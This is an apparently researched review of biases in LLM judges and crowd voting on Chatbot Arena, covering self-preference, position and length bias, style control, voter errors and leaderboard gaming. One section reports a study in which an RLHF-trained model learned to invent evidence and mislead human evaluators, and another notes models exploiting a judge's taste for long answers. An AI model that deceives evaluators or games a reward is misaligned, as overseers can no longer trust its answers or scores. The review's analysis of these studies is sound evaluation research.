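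*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 judge tool calls, the commands an AI agent sends to other software, and used a program to check them. On average, GPT-5.4 overrated its own calls by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the range of −0.024 to 0.034 for its ratings of four other models' calls. But it overrated the order of its own calls by 0.172, compared with at most 0.008 for any other model, and slightly underrated its own calls on the other three measures.

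*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest null result on a subjective task. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then scored all the models' sets on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other models' sets, but most of the other judges also gave Kimi's sets high scores. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, and 0.18 when they included them.

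The models wrote no text in this experiment, so a judge couldn't favour its own style. This isolates any preference for its own choices, but style can also affect judges in an arena. Chae and colleagues also told judges that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". Sets labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, whether or not the label was true. A judge that doesn't know who wrote the answers, as in a normal arena comparison, would not have this bias.

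Judges of full written answers still show self-preference in recent studies. In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked eight answers and placed their own 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 2.94 places. Poor judging can't explain this, because the other judges placed Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, and a judge ranking at random would have placed them at about 4.5. Sol may still value something in these answers that the other models miss, and the physicians' review that could settle this is unfinished.

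*PRIMEAPE* comes closest to the test with human labels that Roytburg and colleagues recommend. It compares each judge with human annotators and a set of control judges, and takes 100 of its 125 English prompts from AlpacaEval. Self-preference appeared in nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, most clearly for overall quality and for how natural the answer sounded.

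## Do answer order, length and formatting sway judges in the same way in both settings?

Position bias appears in both settings, and it seems to depend more on how hard a pair of answers is to judge than on whether an answer key exists. Researchers test for it by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders and checking whether its choice changes. This requires no reference, unlike measuring self-preference. The test works as well on a poem as on a proof, so position bias is the easiest effect to compare across settings.

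Length and formatting are harder to compare because a reader can have good reasons to want a longer or tidier answer. The longer answer wins about 60% of arena votes, but on verifiable benchmarks it is no more likely to be correct than the shorter one.

### Swapping the answers

Studies report position bias in two ways. One is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers are swapped. The other is how far the judge's rate of choosing the first answer, averaged over both orders, departs from 50%. A judge that always picks the first answer has a flip rate of 100% and a departure of 50 points. A judge that guesses at random between two answers favours neither position, so it has no departure, but its flip rate is still 50%.

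*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026. On pairs from MT-Bench, the median judge was 4.5 points away from 50%. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same family can differ widely. The gap was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and these judges might do better with it on.

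Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the judges tested, yet it almost always gave the same verdict when it judged a pair again, so repeating a question does not expose position bias.

Sixteen of the judges have flip rates for both MT-Bench, which uses human preference as its reference, and JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. The table shows the median and the three judges whose flip rates rose most.

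| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 16 judges | 9% | 17% | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 68% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% | 80% |

Order mattered more on the verifiable pairs, but probably not because they have an answer key. JudgeBench is hard, and a judge that gets only 66% of the pairs right often can't tell which answer is better and may then choose by position. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 96% right, and their flip rates were 0.58 times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench.

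The same reasoning applies when two answers are close in quality. Suppose that coming first adds 0.5 to the log-odds of an answer. If the judge sees no difference between the answers, moving one from second place to first raises the chance that the judge picks it from 38% to 62%. If that answer is clearly better, with log-odds of 3 in its favour, the same move raises the chance only from 92% to 97%.

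The leading models on Arena are much closer together than those in MT-Bench, so judges would probably flip on more than 9% of battles between the leading Arena models. Norman and colleagues did not test arena battles, so this is an inference.

Their two measures are also not fully consistent. Without ties, the departure from 50% can be at most half the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B's departure on MT-Bench was 5.7 points, which would require a flip rate of at least 11.4%, but the reported rate is 7.7%. The researchers measured the two in separate runs and may also have treated ties differently.

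Other studies found higher flip rates. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by Shi and others, with rates of 25% to 50%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Random guessing among "A", "B" and "tie" would give 67%, so the Llama model must have strongly favoured one position.

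Small samples can make judges look more different than they are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. That four-question gap could easily be chance, though the study treats it as a substantive difference. In the much larger test by Norman and colleagues, the two models departed from 50% by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 5.0 points.

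Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a general preference for one position. But it doesn't recover the information lost on pairs where the verdict flips, since those verdicts don't show which answer the judge rates as better regardless of order.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

Swapping the order of answers can't test for length bias because the longer answer stays longer in either position. Researchers can instead ask a model for longer or shorter answers and see how its score changes. Dubois and colleagues did this on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline.

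GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when given a one-sentence instruction to answer with as much detail as possible. When instructed instead to be concise while still including all necessary information, it won 22.9%.

To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation,

P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(L / s) + ψ × d)

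Here σ is the logistic function used in the Bradley-Terry model, and θ is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. L is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, each additional paragraph counts for less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The regression estimates φ, the effect of length, separately for each model.

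The corrected win rate is what the formula predicts when L is zero. For example, suppose φ is 1 and a model is as strong as the baseline, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. On an instruction of average difficulty (d = 0), the formula gives a win rate of 68%. Setting L to zero lowers it to 50%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied much less, from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. Models that wrote short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about 56% as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and climbed five places. Open models trained on human feedback lost the most, which fits the researchers' suspicion that some had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

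The corrected ranking also matched Chatbot Arena better, with the rank correlation across 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests the judge had rewarded length more than voters did, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the improvement has a p-value of 0.07. The correction also removes the whole effect of length, including any preference for length that voters share.

### Style control on Arena

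Voters also tend to favour longer answers. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added four terms to Arena's ranking regression, for length in tokens and for the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length, it is a rescaled version of (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional, so 20 extra tokens in A give a ratio of 0.33 when B has 20 tokens but only 0.02 when B has 500.

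| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong model's answer 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place on the November 2026 leaderboard. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text wins only 50.5% of the time. Formatting looks more important when the regression leaves out length, because longer answers tend to have more formatting.

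Style control changed the rankings of several well-known models. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. Formatting can still matter more than length for a particular model. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, but controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

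The coefficients don't show that length itself wins votes. LMSYS notes that on a reasoning question, for example, an answer that sets out its steps is likely to be both longer and better. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but the new coefficients have the same limitation.

A second voting platform shows a similar pattern. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare two answers. The first model's answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th among 13 models.

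Users of that platform also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may associate a long wait with careful thought. An LLM judge normally sees only the finished text, so it can't share this preference.

### Comparing judges with voters on the same pairs

Evidence that both judges and voters favour length doesn't show which of them favours it more. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* tests this directly by comparing LLM judges with the people who voted on the same answers. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues assume that

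judge's score = β × voters' preference + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Both the score and the preference are positive when the second answer is better and negative when the first is. Each x is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length. If γ for length is zero, the judge treats length as voters do, though both may still like long answers. A negative γ means the judge rewards length less than voters do. For example, if voters like two answers equally, one is a standard deviation longer, and γ is −0.5, the judge picks the shorter answer 62% of the time, excluding ties.

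The researchers can't observe the voters' underlying preference, so they estimate it from the votes. They convert the judge's probabilities for "first", "tie" and "second" into a single score. They then fit an ordered logistic regression, a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for ties, to predict the votes from that score and the features. If longer answers get more votes than the judge's score predicts, γ for length is negative.

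The arena data were 5,000 randomly chosen single-turn battles. The researchers measured some of their 47 features by simple counts and had GPT-4o-mini score others, such as creativity. They then merged features that tended to occur together, which left 37. Three features had a statistically significant γ after a correction for multiple testing, each of them for all six judges. The last two columns of the table split the length result by type of prompt.

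| Judge | Creativity and engagement | Bold text | Length, all prompts | Length, technical | Length, non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.32 | +0.25 | −0.54 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.64 | +0.50 | −1.02 | −1.03 | −1.09 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −1.27 | +0.74 | −2.05 | −2.36 | −2.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.10 | +0.77 | −1.61 | −1.10 | −2.45 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.78 | +0.66 | −1.17 | −1.07 | −1.25 |
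| Prometheus-v2 | −0.77 | +0.62 | −1.20 | −0.92 | −1.67 |

Every judge rewarded length and creativity less than voters did, and rewarded bold text more. The signs of these differences are easier to interpret than their sizes, because each judge's scores have their own scale (β). GPT-4.1-nano's −2.05 for length therefore doesn't mean that it undervalues length four times as much as GPT-4.1 does.

As on Arena, all six judges rewarded length less than people did on BigGen Bench, where human annotators and judges scored single answers against detailed rubrics. The differences in creativity and bold text seen on Arena did not appear on BigGen Bench. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that Arena's users often come to play with the models, and so enjoy creative answers more.

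They also say that nobody had told the judges to value creativity. This is true of the three GPT judges, but the prompt for the other three included an instruction to consider creativity and novelty "when needed". That prompt also called for concise answers, defined as not verbose, so those three judges may have marked down long answers partly because they were following instructions. The GPT judges had no instruction about conciseness and still rewarded length less than voters did.

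On technical prompts, none of the differences was significant after the correction, and the researchers suggest that judges and voters mainly diverge on subjective content. The estimates don't support this well. For the GPT judges, the effects of length, creativity and bold text are about as large on technical prompts as on the others. Splitting the battles made every effect harder to detect, and even on non-technical prompts the length effect was no longer significant for three of the six judges. The data therefore don't show that judges share voters' tastes on technical questions.

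### Why the two length results disagree

AlpacaEval has helped spread the view that LLM judges overrate length, but in the arena battles they seem to underrate it. The choice of judge doesn't explain the difference, because Maia Polo and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, and found that it rewarded length less than arena voters did (γ = −0.90).

The researchers think the conflict probably arises because their study compares a judge with a voter on single pairs, while Dubois and colleagues compare whole rankings of models. These comparisons can give different results. Length may predict individual votes well because a fuller answer is often more useful, but a model that pads every answer may gain far more on AlpacaEval than on Arena. The researchers consider single pairs the more reliable basis. That is reasonable for studying how a judge treats length, but a developer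 who wants to rank models still has to worry about padding.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this explanation. It compares judges with a baseline that always picks the longer answer. The baseline matched 59.8% of 16,038 arena votes, not far below the 62.8% matched by one GPT-4o-mini judge. But length was a poor guide to which models voters liked. The baseline's ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of only 0.34 with the voters' ranking, compared with 0.88 for that judge's ranking.

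Random errors by the judge could also explain the negative γ. The model assumes that a judge differs from voters only through the listed features, so it leaves these errors out. A judge might value length exactly as voters do but sometimes misjudge the content. When it scores two answers as equal, it has sometimes missed a real advantage. Voters like length, so that advantage is more likely to belong to the longer answer, which will win more votes than the judge's score predicts. The regression will then give a negative γ, as if the judge undervalued length.

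Random errors could explain some of the creativity result in the same way, but they are a less natural explanation for the bold text result. Voters slightly favoured bold text in LMSYS's regression, so random errors should have made judges appear to undervalue it. Judges appeared to overvalue it instead, which makes a real difference in taste between judges and voters more likely.

Simply comparing how often the judge and the voters pick the longer answer has the opposite weakness, because it can exaggerate the judge's preference for length. In the data of Frick and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of all votes but only 52.7% of those where the shorter answer had won. If about 40% of the votes went to the shorter answer, as the baseline's score implies, GPT-4o must have picked the longer answer in roughly 66% of pairs, compared with 60% for voters. GPT-4o may favour length more than voters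 do, but noisy votes would produce the same gap if it shared the voters' preference and applied it more consistently.

One method therefore tends to understate judges' preference for length, and the other tends to overstate it. Neither the arena battles nor AlpacaEval settles whether LLM judges prefer longer answers more strongly than arena voters do. Any difference on typical battles is probably smaller than either method suggests.

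Norman and colleagues argue that length bias has largely faded in recent judges. On MT-Bench, the correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move it by about 0.02, so it is surprising that every judge's value is this close to zero. Combining the two answer orders in the calculation might be cancelling a real effect. Even a true zero would not mean that the judges agree with people who favour longer answers.

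### Longer answers win votes but fail unit tests

The settings differ most clearly on the longer-answer baseline, which uses no judge. Frick and colleagues also applied it to pairs of answers from five verifiable benchmarks. In each pair, the same model wrote one correct and one incorrect answer, so picking at random would be right half the time.

| Pairs | Reference | How often the longer answer is preferred or correct |
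|---|---|---|
| All arena battles | crowd votes | 59.8% |
| Arena battles about code | crowd votes | 61.4% |
| Arena battles about mathematics | crowd votes | 57.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | answer key | 48% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | answer key | 50% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | answer key | 48% |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | program | 52% |
| MBPP-Plus (short Python tasks) | unit tests | 31% |

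The average over the five benchmarks is 46%. On most of them, length barely predicts which answer is right. On MBPP-Plus, the shorter answer is right in 69% of pairs, although arena users who ask about code usually vote for the longer one.

This doesn't prove that those voters are wrong, because arena pairs come from two different models, and the stronger one may write longer answers. The code prompts also differ. A user who asks why a program crashes may want an explanation, while a unit test runs only the code. Frick and colleagues also don't explain why the wrong MBPP-Plus answers tend to be longer.

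The contrast still matters for anyone moving a judge from one setting to the other, because the same preference for length can raise a judge's agreement with arena votes and lower its agreement with benchmark labels. For example, a judge that picked the longer answer 61% of the time, as the voters on code did, and otherwise ignored content would match more than half the votes on code but only 46% of the MBPP-Plus labels.

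### When is a taste for length a bias?

When the reference is an answer key, a judge can favour long or short answers without being biased, if those answers are correct. On MBPP-Plus, a judge that marked every pair correctly would pick the shorter answer 69% of the time, so a simple correlation between length and verdict would wrongly suggest a bias towards brevity.

Length bias is harder to judge with crowd votes because length can be part of what people want. Suppose a user asks for a three-day travel plan, and one answer covers all three days while a shorter one covers only two. A judge that prefers the longer answer is responding to its content, and a correction for length would penalise that answer for being complete. Now suppose the longer answer covers the same two days but restates the request and ends with a summary. A voter might still choose it because it looks more thorough, and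 counting tokens can't distinguish this case from the first.

Maia Polo and colleagues argue that developers who want a judge to match human preferences should correct only the differences between the judge and people. If both value a feature, removing its effect from the judge can reduce their agreement. On this view, a judge used to predict Arena's ordinary ranking should favor longer answers as much as voters do. To predict the style-controlled ranking, the judge would need the same kind of correction that Arena applies to the votes.

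Matching voters is a poor aim if they overlook mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowd workers, experts and LLM judges deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. A judge that copied these ratings would undervalue short, accurate answers.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well models behave. This is a reason not to treat a win on an LLM-judged preference benchmark as evidence of better substance, but it doesn't show that judges care more about style than voters do.

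An experiment could separate the effect of useful detail from that of padding. Researchers would take an answer, write a longer version that adds no information, and show both versions to voters and judges. In a second pair, one answer could include an extra useful detail while staying the same length as the other. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Such trials would show whether voters reward length itself, which regressions on existing battles can't establish.

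## How far can crowd votes be trusted as the reference?

Crowd votes don't reliably show which answer is correct, because a user may miss a mistake or never look for one. More votes average out random voting errors but not the errors that most voters share. They also can't correct for an unusual group of voters or mix of prompts, or for companies that publish only their best results.

### Voters compared with experts

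LMSYS tested its own crowd votes in the 2024 *Chatbot Arena* paper by Chiang and colleagues. It drew a random sample of 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers as experts. The students did not see the models' names, checked facts with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per battle.

Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, which LMSYS took as evidence that the votes were decent. But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles, so any two raters would often agree by chance. The last column below shows how often that would happen, calculated from the published win rates.

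| GPT-4-Turbo against | Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

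In the Llama battles, voters agreed with the first expert no more often than chance. In the other three comparisons between voters and an expert, agreement was 5 to 12 percentage points above chance. The two experts' agreement with each other was 11 points above chance in the Llama battles but only 4 in the GPT-3.5 battles, where the second expert agreed more with the voters than with the first. The chance figures would be somewhat lower if the data include ties, and each agreement rate has a margin of error of at least 5 to 7 points. The study therefore supports the modest claim that votes provide some information about what a careful reader would choose, but less than "83% agreement" suggests.

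GPT-4-Turbo also beat GPT-3.5-Turbo less often with voters (76%) than with the experts (86% on average). Those win rates correspond to leads of about 200 and 315 points on Arena's scale. Random voting mistakes would have this effect, since they pull every win rate towards 50%. Votes can therefore rank two models correctly but still understate the gap between them.

Agreement was lower on Search Arena, a section of the site for models that can search the web. For *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), three experts reviewed 100 votes. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. Some of the disagreement may not be due to voter error, because only the person who wrote a prompt knows what it was for.

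Surge AI was much harsher, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 votes it checked. It does not explain how it chose the votes, who checked them or how it counted ties. If it left ties out, the voters agreed with its checkers no more often than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. Surge AI also has a commercial interest. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, public benchmarks help companies like Surge AI sell data and evaluation products.

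Its examples are more useful than its percentage. In one battle, the winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly pointed out that the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area (117 square inches against 64).

### What voters miss

Mathematics allows a larger check of such mistakes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes that LMArena collected from April to July 2025. They used GPT-5.2 to find 2,773 mathematical prompts with one definite answer, then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the two competing responses to each. The two markers agreed on 2,143 prompts.

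Exactly one response was right on 23% of those prompts, or about 490, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The study does not report how the other 26% split between ties and votes for the wrong response. The two markers may have made some of the same errors, which would make voters look less accurate than they are. Voters did badly on complex formulas and on calculations where precision matters, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

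Both responses were correct on 67% of the prompts, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of these cases. This is reasonable, since one correct solution can be easier to follow than another, but it means that many votes on mathematics don't indicate which response had the correct answer.

A confident tone makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious or authoritative. Paid crowdworkers, who were told to check facts online, marked the answers that contained a factual error. The researchers also marked about 300 of the answers.

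| Hidden instruction | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found the most errors there. With 300 answers across five writing styles, each of the researchers' error rates rests on roughly 15 errors or fewer, so the exact gaps are uncertain. A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings fell much more when a model refused to answer than when it got a fact wrong.

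Citations can also mislead voters. For about 800 Search Arena conversations, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then added the count of each type to a Bradley-Terry regression, as LMSYS did for style control. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large a gain in votes as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

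These are correlations, and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, so length may explain part of the effect. Still, a voter who opened the links would have had a reason to mark down answers with irrelevant citations.

Voters do notice some differences in factual quality. Miroyan and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro against itself on the ordinary text arena, with web search on for one copy and citations hidden. Neither copy had a clear advantage over the 544 battles, but voters significantly preferred the searching copy when they had asked for a fact. They saw no citations, so they were presumably responding to its more precise names, dates and figures.

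If voters overlook errors, a model trained on their votes might learn to hide errors instead of avoiding them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes to predict which answers people like, then trained a language model to score well with the reward model. The language model's task was to answer a question about a long story and argue for its answer.

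Human evaluators with three minutes per question approved the trained model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often than the original model's, although the two models were almost equally accurate. The evaluators accepted 70.2% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 46.7% of the original's. The trained model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its argument consistent.

The experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had serious flaws, which weaken it as direct evidence against arena votes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. The training code also cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information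 needed to answer.

In the replication, training a newer Llama model with the full text raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the shortened stories, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The replication did not repeat the human study. The original result therefore still shows that a persuasive model can fool paid readers who are trying to be accurate, but it is poor evidence that training on arena votes normally produces such a model.

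### Who votes, and on what

Even error-free voters could produce a misleading ranking if they differed from other users or asked unusual questions. LMSYS expected its voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of prompts concerned programming and AI. Some people may also vote dishonestly to move a model up or down the ranking.

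Each model gets a single score, so its overall rank depends on the mix of prompts. In Jung and colleagues' data, none of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Even if every vote were honest, a company that wants a model for its spreadsheets would learn little from the overall ranking.

More than 1,000 prompts were greetings such as "hi there", and users picked a winner in 79% of those battles. In another 205 prompts, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Jung and colleagues warn that such repeats can distort rankings, though the strawberry prompts make up only 0.15% of the data.

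Repeated prompts are a bigger problem if developers can prepare for them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to models made by the AI company Cohere. About a fifth of the prompts were exact or close copies of others, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A company that sees many of one month's prompts can therefore see some of the next month's in advance. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

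The mix of prompts also changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left the site before the rise keeps a score that mostly reflects English prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. In their small simulation, retiring one model while the prompts changed reordered the others.

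### Publishing the best of many private tests

Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. If a company tests several versions and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Each score includes some luck, and the highest one has usually had good luck. For N equally good versions,

expected gain = c × s

where s is the standard error of each score and c depends on N. If the errors follow a normal distribution, c is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

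Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They identified the makers by asking the models who had built them, so a few attributions may be wrong. To see how much luck affects scores, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

In its published reply, Arena correctly attributes the difference to ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points and the margins overlap. But a company exploits this noise when it picks the best of several scores. A 21-point margin means a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high.

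The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulation uses no arena data and that its result depends on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives a similar figure, about 14 points, if the battles are even and nobody votes for a tie. Arena is also right that the gain fades as new votes arrive. Another 3,000 votes would roughly halve it, because the company did not use those votes to choose the model.

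However, real versions differ, and new votes do not remove a lead that reflects a real difference. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, each strong on different benchmarks, scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of more than twice its standard error. A company that releases the version voters like more will keep most of such a lead. Arena sees this as a benefit, because the site has helped the company find its best model. Singh and colleagues see it as overfitting, because the company has adapted its model to one test without making it better in general. More data can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the leaderboard should measure voters' taste.

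The claims also meet on three narrower points:

- Singh and colleagues argue that Arena let a few favoured companies test many versions under an unstated policy. Arena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any company may enter as many models as the site can handle. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere from January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also accepts that larger labs submit more models because they develop more.
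- Singh and colleagues estimate that 41 fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the arena's data, against about 20% each for Google and OpenAI. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of this difference is a matter of definition, because Arena includes models such as Llama, which anyone can download but which are not fully open source. Adding the 29.7% that Singh and colleagues report for these models brings their total to 38.6%.
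- Singh and colleagues trained copies of a small Cohere model on different amounts of arena data. With none, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard-Auto, and with 70% arena data it won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Arena replies that this benchmark uses an LLM judge and no voters, so the experiment can't show a gain on the arena itself.

The last objection is sound, but the experiment still matters for LLM judges. Training on arena data more than doubled the model's win rate when an LLM judge picked the winner, while its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions barely changed (66.5% to 65.9%).

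Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score, but Arena still publishes results only for models the public can use. It promised instead that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Arena also has a commercial interest, because AI labs buy its evaluations, according to Sacra.

### Llama 4 Maverick

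In April 2025, the arena published a score for a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one Meta had released for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the site said that Meta had customised the tested model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human preferences, and that Meta should have made this clearer. The site made more than 2,000 of the model's battles public and added the downloadable version to the arena.

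In Surge AI's example of the style, the model was asked what time it was and replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, when one sentence would have been enough.

The episode combines two problems. First, the published score was for a model that people could not download, which would be misleading regardless of what voters prefer. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, now requires a company to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it turns out to differ. Second, Meta had tuned the model for voters. The policy doesn't forbid this, and if Meta had released the same model, the score would have accurately reflected how much voters liked it.

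### When preference is the right target

There is a good case that the purpose of an arena is to record what users prefer. Miroyan and colleagues treat the winning answer only as the one that better suits the user, not as the correct one. On this view, a win for a charming answer isn't a voting error, because the user may have wanted charm.

This defence works when reading the answer is enough to judge it. A user who asks for a joke knows which one they found funnier, and no expert can overrule that. Votes on greetings, which Jung and colleagues call arbitrary, may partly reflect a real preference for a warmer reply. Voters also adjust their preferences to the task. On Search Arena, length affected votes less than half as much for factual requests as for prompts in general (a coefficient of 0.156 against 0.334), so these users were not simply rewarding the longest text.

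The defence fails when an answer's value depends on something the voter has not checked. The person who asked about the cake pan presumably wanted the batter to fit and would probably have changed their vote after baking the cake, so the vote is a poor record of even their own preference. The same is true of votes for a tax calculation with an error, a program that crashes on unusual input, or a citation to a page about something else. A practical test is whether the voter would keep the vote after learning about the mistake.

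Such prompts are common. Mathematical questions with one definite answer make up only about 2% of the votes in Jung and colleagues' data, but programming makes up a much larger share, and requests for a single fact account for 19% of prompts on Search Arena. Many prompts also combine things a user can judge by reading the response with things they can't. For example, a user can judge the tone of a travel plan, but not whether the museum is open on Mondays. If an LLM judge and the voter disagree about the tone, the vote is the better guide to what that user wanted, but if they disagree because the judge correctly marks a plan down for sending the user to a closed museum, the difference should not be counted as the judge's bias.

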